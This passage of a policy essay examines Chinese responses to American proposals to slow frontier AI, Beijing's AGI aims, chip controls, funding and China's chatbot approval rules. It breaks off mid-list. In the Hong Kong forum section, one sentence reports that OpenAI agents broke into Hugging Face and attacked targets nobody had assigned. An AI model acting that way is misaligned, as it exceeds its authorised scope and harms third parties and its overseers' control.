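Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on telecoms policy whom Stan quotes, found it contradictory that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to slow China down by force first. Amodei combines the two because he thinks democracies can slow only as far as their lead allows. But a Chinese official could agree with everything he writes about safety and still reject the plan, because China would fall further behind and then have to negotiate from that position. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, made the general point to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over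 China risk fragmenting global governance*, that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in an existing technological advantage.

Other Chinese critics questioned the Americans' motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the American leaders were turning themselves from "racers to rule-setters". In the same article, Liu Dian of Fudan University said that established companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests, while smaller rivals would struggle. The newspaper noted that the essay appeared a day after reports that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion in a share listing, and that the company had signed computing contracts worth tens of billions of dollars. It argued that Anthropic would behave differently if it really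 thought the frontier should slow down.

That last complaint is now partly out of date. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who predicted in September that "no company will actually slow down". Anthropic has since put off a pretraining run, and OpenAI has paused some of its work. These delays are short and outsiders can't verify them, but they are more than Ma expected. The commercial motives are real, but a safety rule can be a good idea even if a company profits from it.

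Qi reports a broader claim from several Chinese experts, that the American executives who want to slow down and the officials who refuse to are both trying to contain China. I think containment explains the chip controls in Amodei's plan but not the speed limit.

A government that only wanted to hold China back could tighten export controls without slowing its own companies. Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay American developers and leave Chinese developers free to keep working in the meantime. Liu's point about costs supports China's case a little, since such a law could hurt smaller American firms, but the law would not apply to a training run in Hangzhou.

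Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute in Beijing, told the same newspaper that Americans expect others to treat them as Americans would in the same position. Chen and Chen report a similar view from Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, in *Chinese and US experts agree that AI use in defence sector*. Lee thinks Silicon Valley has taught Washington to expect one country to squash others as one company squashes its competitors. Both men may be right about how Americans think, but we can't infer from that what Beijing would do with a lead.

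Mint likens Beijing's response to Trump's. Both favor continuing development, but Trump called the danger a hoax. On the day of Guo's remarks, by contrast, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework that warned of recursive self-improvement.

### The Hong Kong forum of 2 December

The debate continued two days after the American essays of 30 November, on a panel at a forum that the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. The South China Morning Post reported on the panel on 3 December, and most other accounts, including The Free Press Journal's, draw on that article.

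Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount." *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully, as arguing that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another." He argued that regulators should work on making systems trustworthy and restrict only those that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

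That exception could turn out to be large. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets nobody had given them, so a strict regulator applying Gao's test might well have restricted them. His position is also closer to OpenAI's capability thresholds than it appears from the headlines. The main difference is that OpenAI's proposal requires the developer to make its case beforehand, while Gao, in the reports of his remarks, does not say who would test a system or at what stage.

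Gong Ke, who heads the Chinese Institute for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He described AI as an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He wanted to treat it like civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents. For the new US–China incident channel, he suggested that the two governments agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

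Aviation is a more demanding model than Gong's remarks imply. Regulators don't let a new type of airliner carry passengers until its maker has shown that it is safe, and they ground whole fleets after unexplained crashes. In March 2019, China's own aviation regulator was among the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, ahead of its American counterpart. An AI regulator with those powers could hold up a developer for months, whatever the market wanted. (The analogy fits the release of a model better than its training, since aircraft makers may design and build prototypes before certification.)

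Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, moderated the session. He warned that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on the forum, he thinks recursive self-improvement has already begun and may prefer better monitoring of models to slower development.

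Xue's warning is a problem for Gao's rule. If nobody can tell beforehand that a model will be able to rewrite its goals, a regulator who restricts only such models will act after the model exists, and perhaps after a developer has used it or published its weights. Acting sooner would mean stopping short of the suspected limit and testing before continuing, which is a form of pacing. Xue doesn't draw that conclusion in his reported remarks, but it follows from them.

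The three are well-connected advisers who don't set policy, but their remarks reflect respectable opinion in Beijing. The official news agency's report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (Xie, 2026), covers the welcoming speeches and Hong Kong's hopes of becoming a platform for AI governance but omits the exchange about slowing down. The agency would probably have reported that exchange if Beijing had meant the panel as a formal answer to Amodei and Altman.

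The panellists did see room for the two countries to work together on safety, but the official channel for this has been quiet. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Apec summit in Shenzhen in November, according to The Free Press Journal.

### What Beijing offers instead

China's alternative predates Amodei's essay by two months. On 17 July, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by calling for a "symphony of global cooperation" (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). He announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai.

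Twenty-nine countries signed the founding document. Hajdari names Russia, Brazil, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among them. No major Western democracy joined, including the United States and Britain, and neither did the European Union. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the conference. China is staffing the organisation from its own ministries. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and said he was answering "the call of the Global South" for a bigger say in the rules.

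Xi also urged countries to take the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. Chan reports in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference, and said that at 2.8 trillion parameters it would be the world's largest open-source model. A government that can't afford to train a frontier model benefits from a free one it can run on its own machines, and would gain very little from an American plan to slow down and guard the best models more closely.

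The other half of the appeal is to the United Nations, which Xi wants to take the lead in regulating AI. In June the Foreign Ministry said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Chen reports that China's ambassador Jia Guide presented his country as a pioneer in helping others build AI capacity at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July. Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so China can hope for a majority there that it would never find in a group of rich democracies. Assembly resolutions are not binding, so one on AI would be unlikely to slow Chinese developers down.

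Most of what Beijing has announced concerns access to AI and a say in its rules. None of it limits how capable models may become or how fast developers may improve them. The new organisation could not control the speed of frontier development by itself, because most of the world's strongest models are built by American companies, and the United States is not a member.

Support for open models also sits awkwardly with Gao's exception. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no regulator can restrict it, even if someone later finds that it can rewrite its goals. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argues that openness makes AI safer, because outsiders can look for weaknesses and build defences. That helps with flaws that someone can repair. It does not help much with a dangerous ability in a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. (Nvidia also has a commercial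 reason to like open models, since everyone who runs one needs chips.)

### Chinese scientists who have asked for limits

Some of China's most prominent computer scientists have signed texts that go well beyond Gao's position. All of these texts predate this year's dispute.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences both signed it. The statement did not include any specific limit on AI.

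In March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One is that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Others cover deception, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and serious cyberattacks. The signatories included Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

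Yao, Zhang and Xue also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Western colleagues, which appeared in *Science* two months later. They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. The moderator in Hong Kong had therefore already endorsed the idea that a state should sometimes stop development.

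The strongest text is the Statement on Superintelligence, which Yao and Zhang signed. The Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, published it in October 2025. The statement goes much further than Amodei's speed limit and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably and the public strongly supports developing it.

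Xi wrote to Yao in 2024 to mark his twenty years of teaching in China, so a Chinese scientist can evidently ask for strict limits on AI and stay in official favour. This shows that the subject is open for discussion among the elite, but not that the leadership agrees with Yao. These signatures also don't amount to support for Amodei, because his plan would not treat American and Chinese developers alike, as a worldwide ban would.

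### What a refusal can show

When Beijing's spokesmen rejected Amodei's plan in September, their refusal was weak evidence of whether China would accept a mutual, verified limit. A government determined to race and take the lead would have rejected the plan, but so would one that would gladly accept such a limit, because the plan kept chips from China and aimed to widen the American lead. Beijing also had reason to refuse because Xi was due to meet Trump ten days later, and a negotiator who makes concessions before talks begin gets nothing for them.

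The silence of Chinese companies is similarly hard to interpret. Mint notes that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for slower development on safety grounds. Some surely don't want a slowdown, but after two ministries condemned the idea, any executive who supported it would have publicly contradicted the government.

In official statements, Beijing objects to chip controls, exclusion from rule-making and the stated aim of a larger American lead. Washington has never made an offer without those features. Such an offer would at least force Beijing to give a different answer. Gao's remarks suggest that some in Beijing would still refuse, since an adviser who puts development first objects to slowing down on any terms.

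Beijing has already agreed to some limits on AI, mostly narrow or loosely worded. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, along with the United States. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese and American experts at the forum that Chen and Chen describe wanted to restrict military uses of AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu joined 15 other companies in pledging not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The pledge is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

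China's history with nuclear testing suggests how its position on AI could change. In 1963 Beijing denounced the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere as a fraud by the powers that already had the bomb. It tested its own the next year. It carried out its last atmospheric test in 1980, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which it has never ratified, in 1996, weeks after a final underground test. Its refusal lasted until it had the weapons it wanted. One case from another technology proves little, but if Chinese leaders think about AI in the same way, they will be readier to accept a limit when they are level with the United States than when they are behind. Amodei's plan to negotiate from a wider lead would then make agreement harder.

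## Whether China's leaders seek AGI and feel locked into a race

Arguments about Beijing's aims usually mix two questions: whether China's leaders believe AGI is near and want it first, and whether they feel unable to stop competing. The answers can differ. Leaders who think AGI is decades away may still feel they can't ease off in AI, because a rival with better chips could use those chips as leverage. And leaders who badly want AGI might give up the attempt if the other side did.

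A government is locked into a race if it believes that its rival will not stop, that coming second is intolerable, and that no enforceable deal could end the race. Without the first belief, it could wait for the rival to stop; without the second, it could accept second place; and without the third, it could sign a deal.

Direct evidence of what China's leaders believe is scarce. The Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials, discusses AI in closed study sessions. Outsiders see only summaries, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech in July. (DigiChina is a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.) Analysts therefore study the leaders' wording, how Party newspapers later explain it, and where the money goes.

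### A term with two meanings

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan's many research topics included mathematical models and theory for 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence". But the first two characters mean "general-purpose", so the term can also refer to AI that handles many kinds of task without approaching human ability.

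Johnson (2025), *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, is the fullest case that China's leaders want AGI. Johnson argues that the 2017 plan made general intelligence a core research target. High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese technology, points out that the term appears only once in the plan, in passing.

The budget for the Chinese government's much-advertised AI "megaproject" suggests that the country's leaders were not racing to AGI at the time. In spring 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between two invented characters, a Believer who thinks China is racing to AGI and a Skeptic who doubts it. The Skeptic notes that the megaproject came to about $300 million, which officials divided among dozens of small research projects. The priorities were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving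 cars and factory automation.

At a Politburo study session he led in October 2018, Xi called AI a strategic lever for seizing the initiative in global technological competition and urged scientists to venture into unexplored territory. Johnson says the speech presupposed an ambition to build AGI, even though Xi did not use the term. That inference is generous, since a leader who wanted only better surveillance and driverless cars would also ask for breakthroughs in basic theory. The speech is better evidence on whether Xi feels able to stop competing, because he was already describing AI as a contest between countries four years before ChatGPT and the broad American chip controls of October 2022.

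In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo stressed the development of 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence") and the importance of an "innovation ecosystem" around it. According to ChinaTalk, this was the first time the top leaders had used the term. The Believer argues that everyone was talking about human-level AI that spring, so the leaders must have had it in mind. The Skeptic replies that they may just have meant chatbots like ChatGPT.

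A People's Daily article a couple of months later supports the Skeptic's view. It referred to the meeting and explained the term by contrasting specialised AI with AI that can do several kinds of task, which it described as still in its "early stages". Chinese officials learn from such articles how to interpret a new phrase from top leaders, so the article is stronger evidence than an ordinary newspaper column. The industry ministry then listed 通用人工智能 in a funding round along with humanoid robots, brain–computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, about a hundredth of the number in the largest American clusters by then.

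Some parts of the Chinese state did use "general AI" to mean something closer to human intelligence. In 2020 the Beijing city government helped set up an institute for general AI under Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision researcher who had returned from California. Johnson reports that its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of people. In May 2023 the city also promised to explore "new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. Other local governments held competitions. One in Anhui province had more than 300 project teams, but it was for applications of general AI.

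### What leaders and advisers said in 2025

Gao Wen, the adviser who told the Hong Kong forum that development is paramount, has briefed Xi on AI. In February 2025 he wrote in the People's Daily that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition".

Gao's article refers to AGI more clearly than the Politburo's phrase does, because "strong AI" has long meant machines with human-like general intelligence. The rest of his sentence plainly describes a race. But Gao runs a state laboratory, so when he calls his own field a commanding height, he is also asking for funding.

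Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang took a different line at about the same time, saying China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's Believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to calm the Americans, and it may be, since such a remark is easy to make. But Ding leads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, which would be an obvious body to run a crash programme if China had one.

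DeepSeek's success that winter brought its founder, Liang Wenfeng, meetings with Premier Li Qiang and with Xi. The Believer takes these as a sign that the state had begun to take AGI seriously. The Skeptic notes that the best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. Liang reportedly discussed the government's annual work report with Li. The finished report promised wider use of large models, as well as AI-equipped phones and computers, but no AGI programme, whether or not Liang had lobbied for one.

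Xi held his next study session on AI in April 2025, nearly seven years after the first. In Johnson's translation, he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The Chinese phrase, 占领先机、赢得优势, has no word for "decisive". A plainer translation would be "get in early and gain the upper hand", which a leader could say about any promising industry. At the same session, Xi called for "application-oriented" AI and for hardware and software that China controls itself. Johnson interprets the session as a tacit endorsement of AGI as something within reach. The summary of the session is as consistent with ordinary industrial policy as it is with that reading.

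The choice of speaker may be more revealing. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society says in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session that Xi uses these meetings to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy, and that experts use them to inform the leaders. The expert at this session was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Qian reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Zheng thinks AGI would require a machine not only to process data but also to sense its surroundings, deal with objects and people, and adjust as they change. So Xi has listened to a scientist who takes AGI seriously, though it is not public whether Zheng talked about AGI that day.

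In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. It opens with a promise of a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces and deep changes in the relations of production, terms Marxists use to describe a new era of history. Johnson concludes that the plan raised AGI to the level of long-term national planning, but High Capacity notes that the plan does not refer to AGI directly.

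The targets in the State Council's plan are about adoption. More than 70% of users should have the new generation of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". If the cabinet expected machines to outthink people by 2030, it would probably have set a more urgent goal for that year.

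### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, is the most authoritative text so far to use the term, in the phrase "explore development paths for artificial general intelligence" (探索通用人工智能发展路径). The first half of that sentence encourages work on agents, robots, groups of AI systems that work together, and AI that handles images and sound as well as text. The next sentence promotes "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型) alongside models for particular industries.

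Qian points out that the plan lists AGI and general-purpose models separately, so AGI must now mean something more than a versatile chatbot. This largely removes the ambiguity that had supported the sceptical reading since 2017. She still describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is close and will change everything.

"Explore" is a weak verb for a Chinese plan, and the plan's executive summary leaves AGI out. A contributor to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, remarked that AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages. But the plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous one, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). Also in the DigiChina forum, the writer Johanna Costigan finds it telling that official signals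 on AGI are sparse, and equally telling that there are any.

Chorzempa also finds plenty of competitive language. The drafters write about winning the "strategic initiative" amid "fierce international competition", and borrow military phrases about storming fortified positions. He compares this with the American AI plan's aim of unchallenged dominance. But the commanding heights the Chinese drafters want to seize are AI's industrial applications (抢占人工智能产业应用制高点). That is a competition to use AI best, which does not depend on being the first to build AGI.

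Qian traces the half-sentence to scientists who have been pressing their ideas on the government. The plan's list of technologies closely matches the route to AGI these scientists had already described. Many of them think human-level intelligence needs a body. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began studying the subject in the 1980s, expects AI to learn first from people, then from virtual worlds, and finally from acting in the physical world. On this view, progress will be slower than American laboratories predict, because robots have to gather experience in real time.

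Qian suspects the chip shortage made this theory more attractive. China would be losing if AGI depended mainly on compute, but it has more robots and factories than the United States. She thinks officials who support robotics are probably worried about a shrinking workforce and have not given much thought to machines that improve themselves. If the scientists did persuade the leaders, China would probably expand its robotics programme first and only later, if at all, rush to automate AI research.

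### Jamestown's case and the sceptics' case

Johnson says China's leaders treat frontier research and wide deployment as two parts of one strategy. In his account, deployment brings growth and political legitimacy, while research frees China from dependence on foreign technology. If he is right, spending on AI in factories doesn't show that the leaders have given up on AGI, just as selling office software doesn't show that American labs have.

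A recent article in The Wire China, a news magazine, also complains that analysts took Beijing's interest in deployment as indifference to AGI, and were then shocked when two strong Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, came out. Those models show that some Chinese developers care about the frontier. They are weaker evidence of Xi's views, because Moonshot could build a good model whether or not he believed in AGI.

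Johnson gets the documents wrong. In June 2025 the industry ministry discussed "general large models" for manufacturing, and he concludes that AGI had been written into national industrial strategy. He calls the contents of the AI+ plan "AGI-adjacent" and says the State Council "effectively designated" applied AGI as a benchmark. He also writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能, although he has already quoted the 2017 plan using it.

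Johnson said in his paper that AGI was becoming an explicit goal. The Five-Year Plan, the country's main planning document, came out five months later and supports that claim by including AGI. But the same passage separates AGI from general-purpose models, which weakens much of his earlier evidence because it depends on treating them as one.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the race is mostly American, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke gave the opposite account in a 2025 article for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found it unclear whether the top leaders want AGI, and said those leaders had not made it a national priority or target. They also saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan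 Project for AGI. ChinaTalk likewise judged the Skeptic the winner of its debate, because it found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon.

Both assessments predate the Five-Year Plan, and the claim that AGI is not a national priority is now too strong. AGI is now an official research interest, but the published plan still doesn't give it a deadline, a budget or a responsible ministry.

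A secret programme would leave fewer traces in public documents, but it should leave some elsewhere, such as leading researchers who stop publishing. Rendall and colleagues note that neither China nor the United States yet shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Several of the best Chinese models are free for anyone to download, which would make little sense if China were pursuing a lasting advantage over everyone else.

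Laboratories' work may matter more for a slowdown than leaders' beliefs about AGI. Qian describes a state-backed institute in Shanghai whose system feeds records of its own work back into training. The institute claimed the system had found more than 100 new model designs in two days. In February 2026 the developer MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither organisation mentioned recursive self-improvement. Automating research is useful to a developer whatever it thinks about AGI, so China could reach a dangerous kind of self-improvement without any leader having decided to race for it.

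### What the money buys

In January 2025, the Bank of China, one of the big state banks, announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years. Officials from the main economic ministries attended the announcement. The bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, called large models a strategic pillar of national security. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that this is clear evidence of commitment.

The Chinese funding comes to $28 billion a year, while OpenAI and its partners intended to spend $100 billion a year on the Stargate data centres. Much of the Chinese sum consists of loans, bonds and leasing, which banks expect to be repaid. The money also has to cover chips, data, robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. State banks dislike risk, and the Skeptic doubts that they would back research that might produce nothing. The Believer can point out that Ge named computing centres in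 China's eight national data hubs as a priority, so a good part of the money may go into compute.

Alibaba's spending plan is closer to the American kind. In early 2025 the company committed 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, to cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than its total capital spending in the previous decade. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the ultimate goal and gave a commercial reason. He argued that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so AI that could do most human work would create the largest industry on earth.

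Alibaba's plan averages about $17.5 billion a year. In 2024 Amazon spent $78 billion, Microsoft $76 billion and Google $53 billion, on average about four times as much. The four largest American cloud companies have announced $650 billion for 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each, or about nine times Alibaba's yearly rate. Alibaba and its Chinese competitors may well have raised their plans since early 2025, but they would have needed enormous increases to keep the gap from widening.

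In the latest figures on the state's side, which cover bank lending, Triolo reported in DigiChina in March 2026 that some large Chinese banks wanted to increase loans to innovative companies by about 30%. Small and medium-sized technology firms already owed 3.63 trillion yuan at the end of 2025. Only part of this lending is for AI, and lending to many small firms is a way to build a broad industry. A state in a hurry to reach AGI would be more likely to pick a few laboratories and fund them fully.

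Low spending is not conclusive evidence of what China's leaders want, because even leaders desperate for AGI would have fewer chips to buy under export controls. The $47 billion third round of China's national chip fund is just as hard to interpret, because Beijing would want its own chips for weapons, cars and phones as well as for AGI.

China's use of the chips it has is a better test. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, the size then in use in the United States. Instead, companies and local governments spread them over many smaller data centres and left a lot of them idle. If the leaders had believed that AGI was close and that whoever reached it first would win, they could have gathered those chips in a few places. The Believer blames the lack of large clusters on American export controls,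 but although these explain why China has fewer chips, they don't explain why it scattered them.

The Five-Year Plan includes measures to reduce the waste. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that the government is building a national network to send computing work to data centres with spare capacity. It also wants to stop local officials from building centres nobody needs, and to move companies onto large commercial clouds. By her figures, about 28% of Chinese organisations' computing is in the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States.

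This gives Beijing more control over compute, but it does not concentrate compute for AGI. Training a frontier model requires huge numbers of chips, usually in one place, that constantly exchange data over very fast connections. A network that sends jobs from a hospital or a car maker to half-empty data centres helps spread AI through the economy, but it is of little use for training frontier models.

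One line in the plan calls for 论证建设超大规模智算集群, which means studying the case for building ultra-large AI computing clusters. If such a cluster is built and the state gives most of its computing power to one or two developers, the Believer will have much better evidence than any speech has provided.

### ChinaTalk's two signs at the end of 2026

ChinaTalk said in 2025 that its conclusion could change if the government or major investors started "radically centralizing resources" and changed their public tone.

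On resources, Beijing has taken more control over where data centres go and is considering very large ones, but neither step is radical. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and the other Chinese developers remain separate companies that compete for customers and staff. In *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast from April 2025, China's leader recognises the importance of AGI in the middle of 2026 and begins to nationalise AI research. That date has passed without any visible merger of the Chinese laboratories. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a visit to China's main AI conference in July, found that developers still wanted more high-end chips but had reorganised around the shortage. One burden was the time engineers spent adapting models to Chinese chips.

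The tone has shifted a little further. In March the government wrote AGI into the Five-Year Plan as a subject of its own, and in July Xi gave a rare speech on AI in person at the conference. But to audiences abroad he emphasized cooperation and access for poorer countries. No Chinese leader is known to have said that China must reach AGI before the United States, or that it expects AGI within a few years.

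Anthropic's Mythos model seemed the development most likely to shock China's leaders, because its skill at finding ways into computer systems gave even governments with no interest in AGI a reason to worry. One Chinese security analyst, clearly alarmed, compared it to a Gatling gun. Senior leaders do not appear to have reacted in public, so it is not known whether they were alarmed too.

Alarm would not necessarily make China's leaders race either. ChinaTalk's speculative *China's Mythos Moment* imagines Ding asking developers to share breakthrough models with ministries and large companies before releasing them. In the same scenario, Zhipu is frightened by what its own new model can do, so it delays the launch and takes a safety project to the internet regulator. This is plausible, because a Party that fears losing control may respond to a dangerous capability by supervising its developers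 more closely. But the scenario is not evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

### Whether Beijing is locked in

Chinese leaders have good reason to believe that the United States will not stop. Trump has said so publicly, and his government's AI plan sets dominance as its goal. The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI are too short and too hard to verify to have changed many minds in Beijing.

There is much less evidence that China's leaders find second place intolerable. American developers have led on frontier models since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and Xi's government has responded with adoption targets, cheap loans and half a sentence on AGI. Gong Ke, another of the Hong Kong panellists, has said that bringing AI to everyone matters more to China than chasing AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, thinks China should use AI on practical problems and leave the philosophical ones to the Americans.

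China's leaders do seem to find dependence on foreign technology intolerable. Xi's April 2025 remarks and the Five-Year Plan both use the phrase 自主可控, roughly "under our own control", to describe the hardware and software that AI runs on. Unlike being first to AGI, self-sufficiency in chips is a goal that two countries can both reach. China can therefore be unable to stop developing its own chips while remaining fairly relaxed about who has the best model this year.

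The hardest question to answer is whether China's leaders see an enforceable way out of the race. They say they want international rules, and The Wire China article finds a strong appetite for cooperation on risks, including with the United States. But Beijing has not proposed a verified limit on training, and Washington has not offered one on equal terms. Chinese officials also know that a new American president can undo what the last one agreed to, so they may privately think that no such deal would hold.

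On this evidence, China's leaders seem locked into a contest for technological independence but not, so far, into a race for AGI. If so, an American pause would do little to slow China's chip programme, because the export controls would remain. The pause would not automatically cause a Chinese sprint either. China's leaders have not treated the American lead in models as an emergency, and they would first have to decide that taking the lead was worth diverting chips and money from their other goals for AI.

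### How Americans could create the race they fear

That decision could come, and American policy might help bring it about. Rendall and colleagues share the sceptics' fear that talk of a race could become self-fulfilling. This could happen without anyone being foolish or dishonest. If the United States restricted chip sales because it assumed that China was racing, Chinese leaders might conclude that America meant to keep them behind for good. They would then treat AI as a matter of national security and spend heavily on their own chips. They would also be less willing to accept limits on AI, which might keep them in second place. Americans would take the spending and the refusals as proof that China had been racing all along, and tighten the restrictions.

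The broad chip controls more likely strengthened China's policy of seeking technological independence than created it. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and Xi was already talking about control over key technologies in 2018. Triolo says the 2021 Five-Year Plan, which came before the controls, treated AI and semiconductors within a familiar framework of modernisation. He finds the 2026 plan sharper and more concerned with security, especially with breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies. The controls may not explain all of that change, because generative AI also became important between the two plans and would have raised AI's place in any government's priorities.

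American restrictions cause resentment. People Asia Society staff met in July complained more about export controls and the Entity List, the US government's blacklist of foreign organisations, than about tariffs. They asked for removal from the list more often than any other goodwill gesture. The list includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which helped organise the 2024 meeting where Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI. Blacklisting the academy has made life harder for some of the people in China most open to limits.

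Chip controls can also push Chinese leaders away from an AGI race. Schaefer thinks the controls are making the government concentrate on getting more out of existing hardware. If Qian is right, they have also encouraged scientists to favour theories of AGI in which compute matters less. Leaders who can't get enough chips to race have a motive to conclude that racing is the wrong approach, and they might change their minds if they had plenty.

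In December 2025 Washington decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. China's Five-Year Plan three months later still called for self-reliance. This is only weak evidence that US export controls are not the main cause of China's drive for independence. Officials had been drafting the plan well before the decision, and because Washington can withdraw the concession, Beijing has little reason to stop building its own chips.

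Better evidence would come from how and when Beijing changed course. If American talk of a race were the cause, Chinese leaders would cite American AGI programmes to justify their own, soon after a new American restriction or state project. They would move chips from ordinary users to a few laboratories, and restrict travel and publication by leading researchers. Advisers who favour international limits would lose access to the leadership. If the same changes followed an impressive new model instead, the technology itself would be the more likely cause, and friendlier American policy might not have prevented them.

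In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Sixteen months later, in its main planning document, China promised only to explore paths to AGI and to study whether to build very large computing clusters. The US government had not adopted the recommendation by then, so Chinese leaders have yet to show how they would respond if it did.

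## What China's rules require of frontier developers

A Chinese company has to satisfy the government that a chatbot is safe before opening it to the public in China. No American federal law requires anything similar. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, many Chinese experts think China already has fairly comprehensive AI governance. Some ask why the United States, which lacks even a basic federal framework, keeps presenting itself as the leader on AI safety.

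Sceptics answer that "safe" here mostly means politically safe. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, says that China built its early AI rules around controlling the flow of information, while people in the West were starting to worry about other kinds of safety. A model could give approved answers about Taiwan and still help someone hack into a power grid.

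Both descriptions of the rules are fair, but how much a rule matters for a slowdown depends mainly on whether it covers training and a company's internal use of its models, or only public launches.

### How a chatbot gets approved

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other agencies published in July 2023. They took effect on 15 August. Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that covers nearly every general-purpose chatbot. A company can't launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing, so the filing works like a licence.

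A company with its own model goes through roughly these steps:

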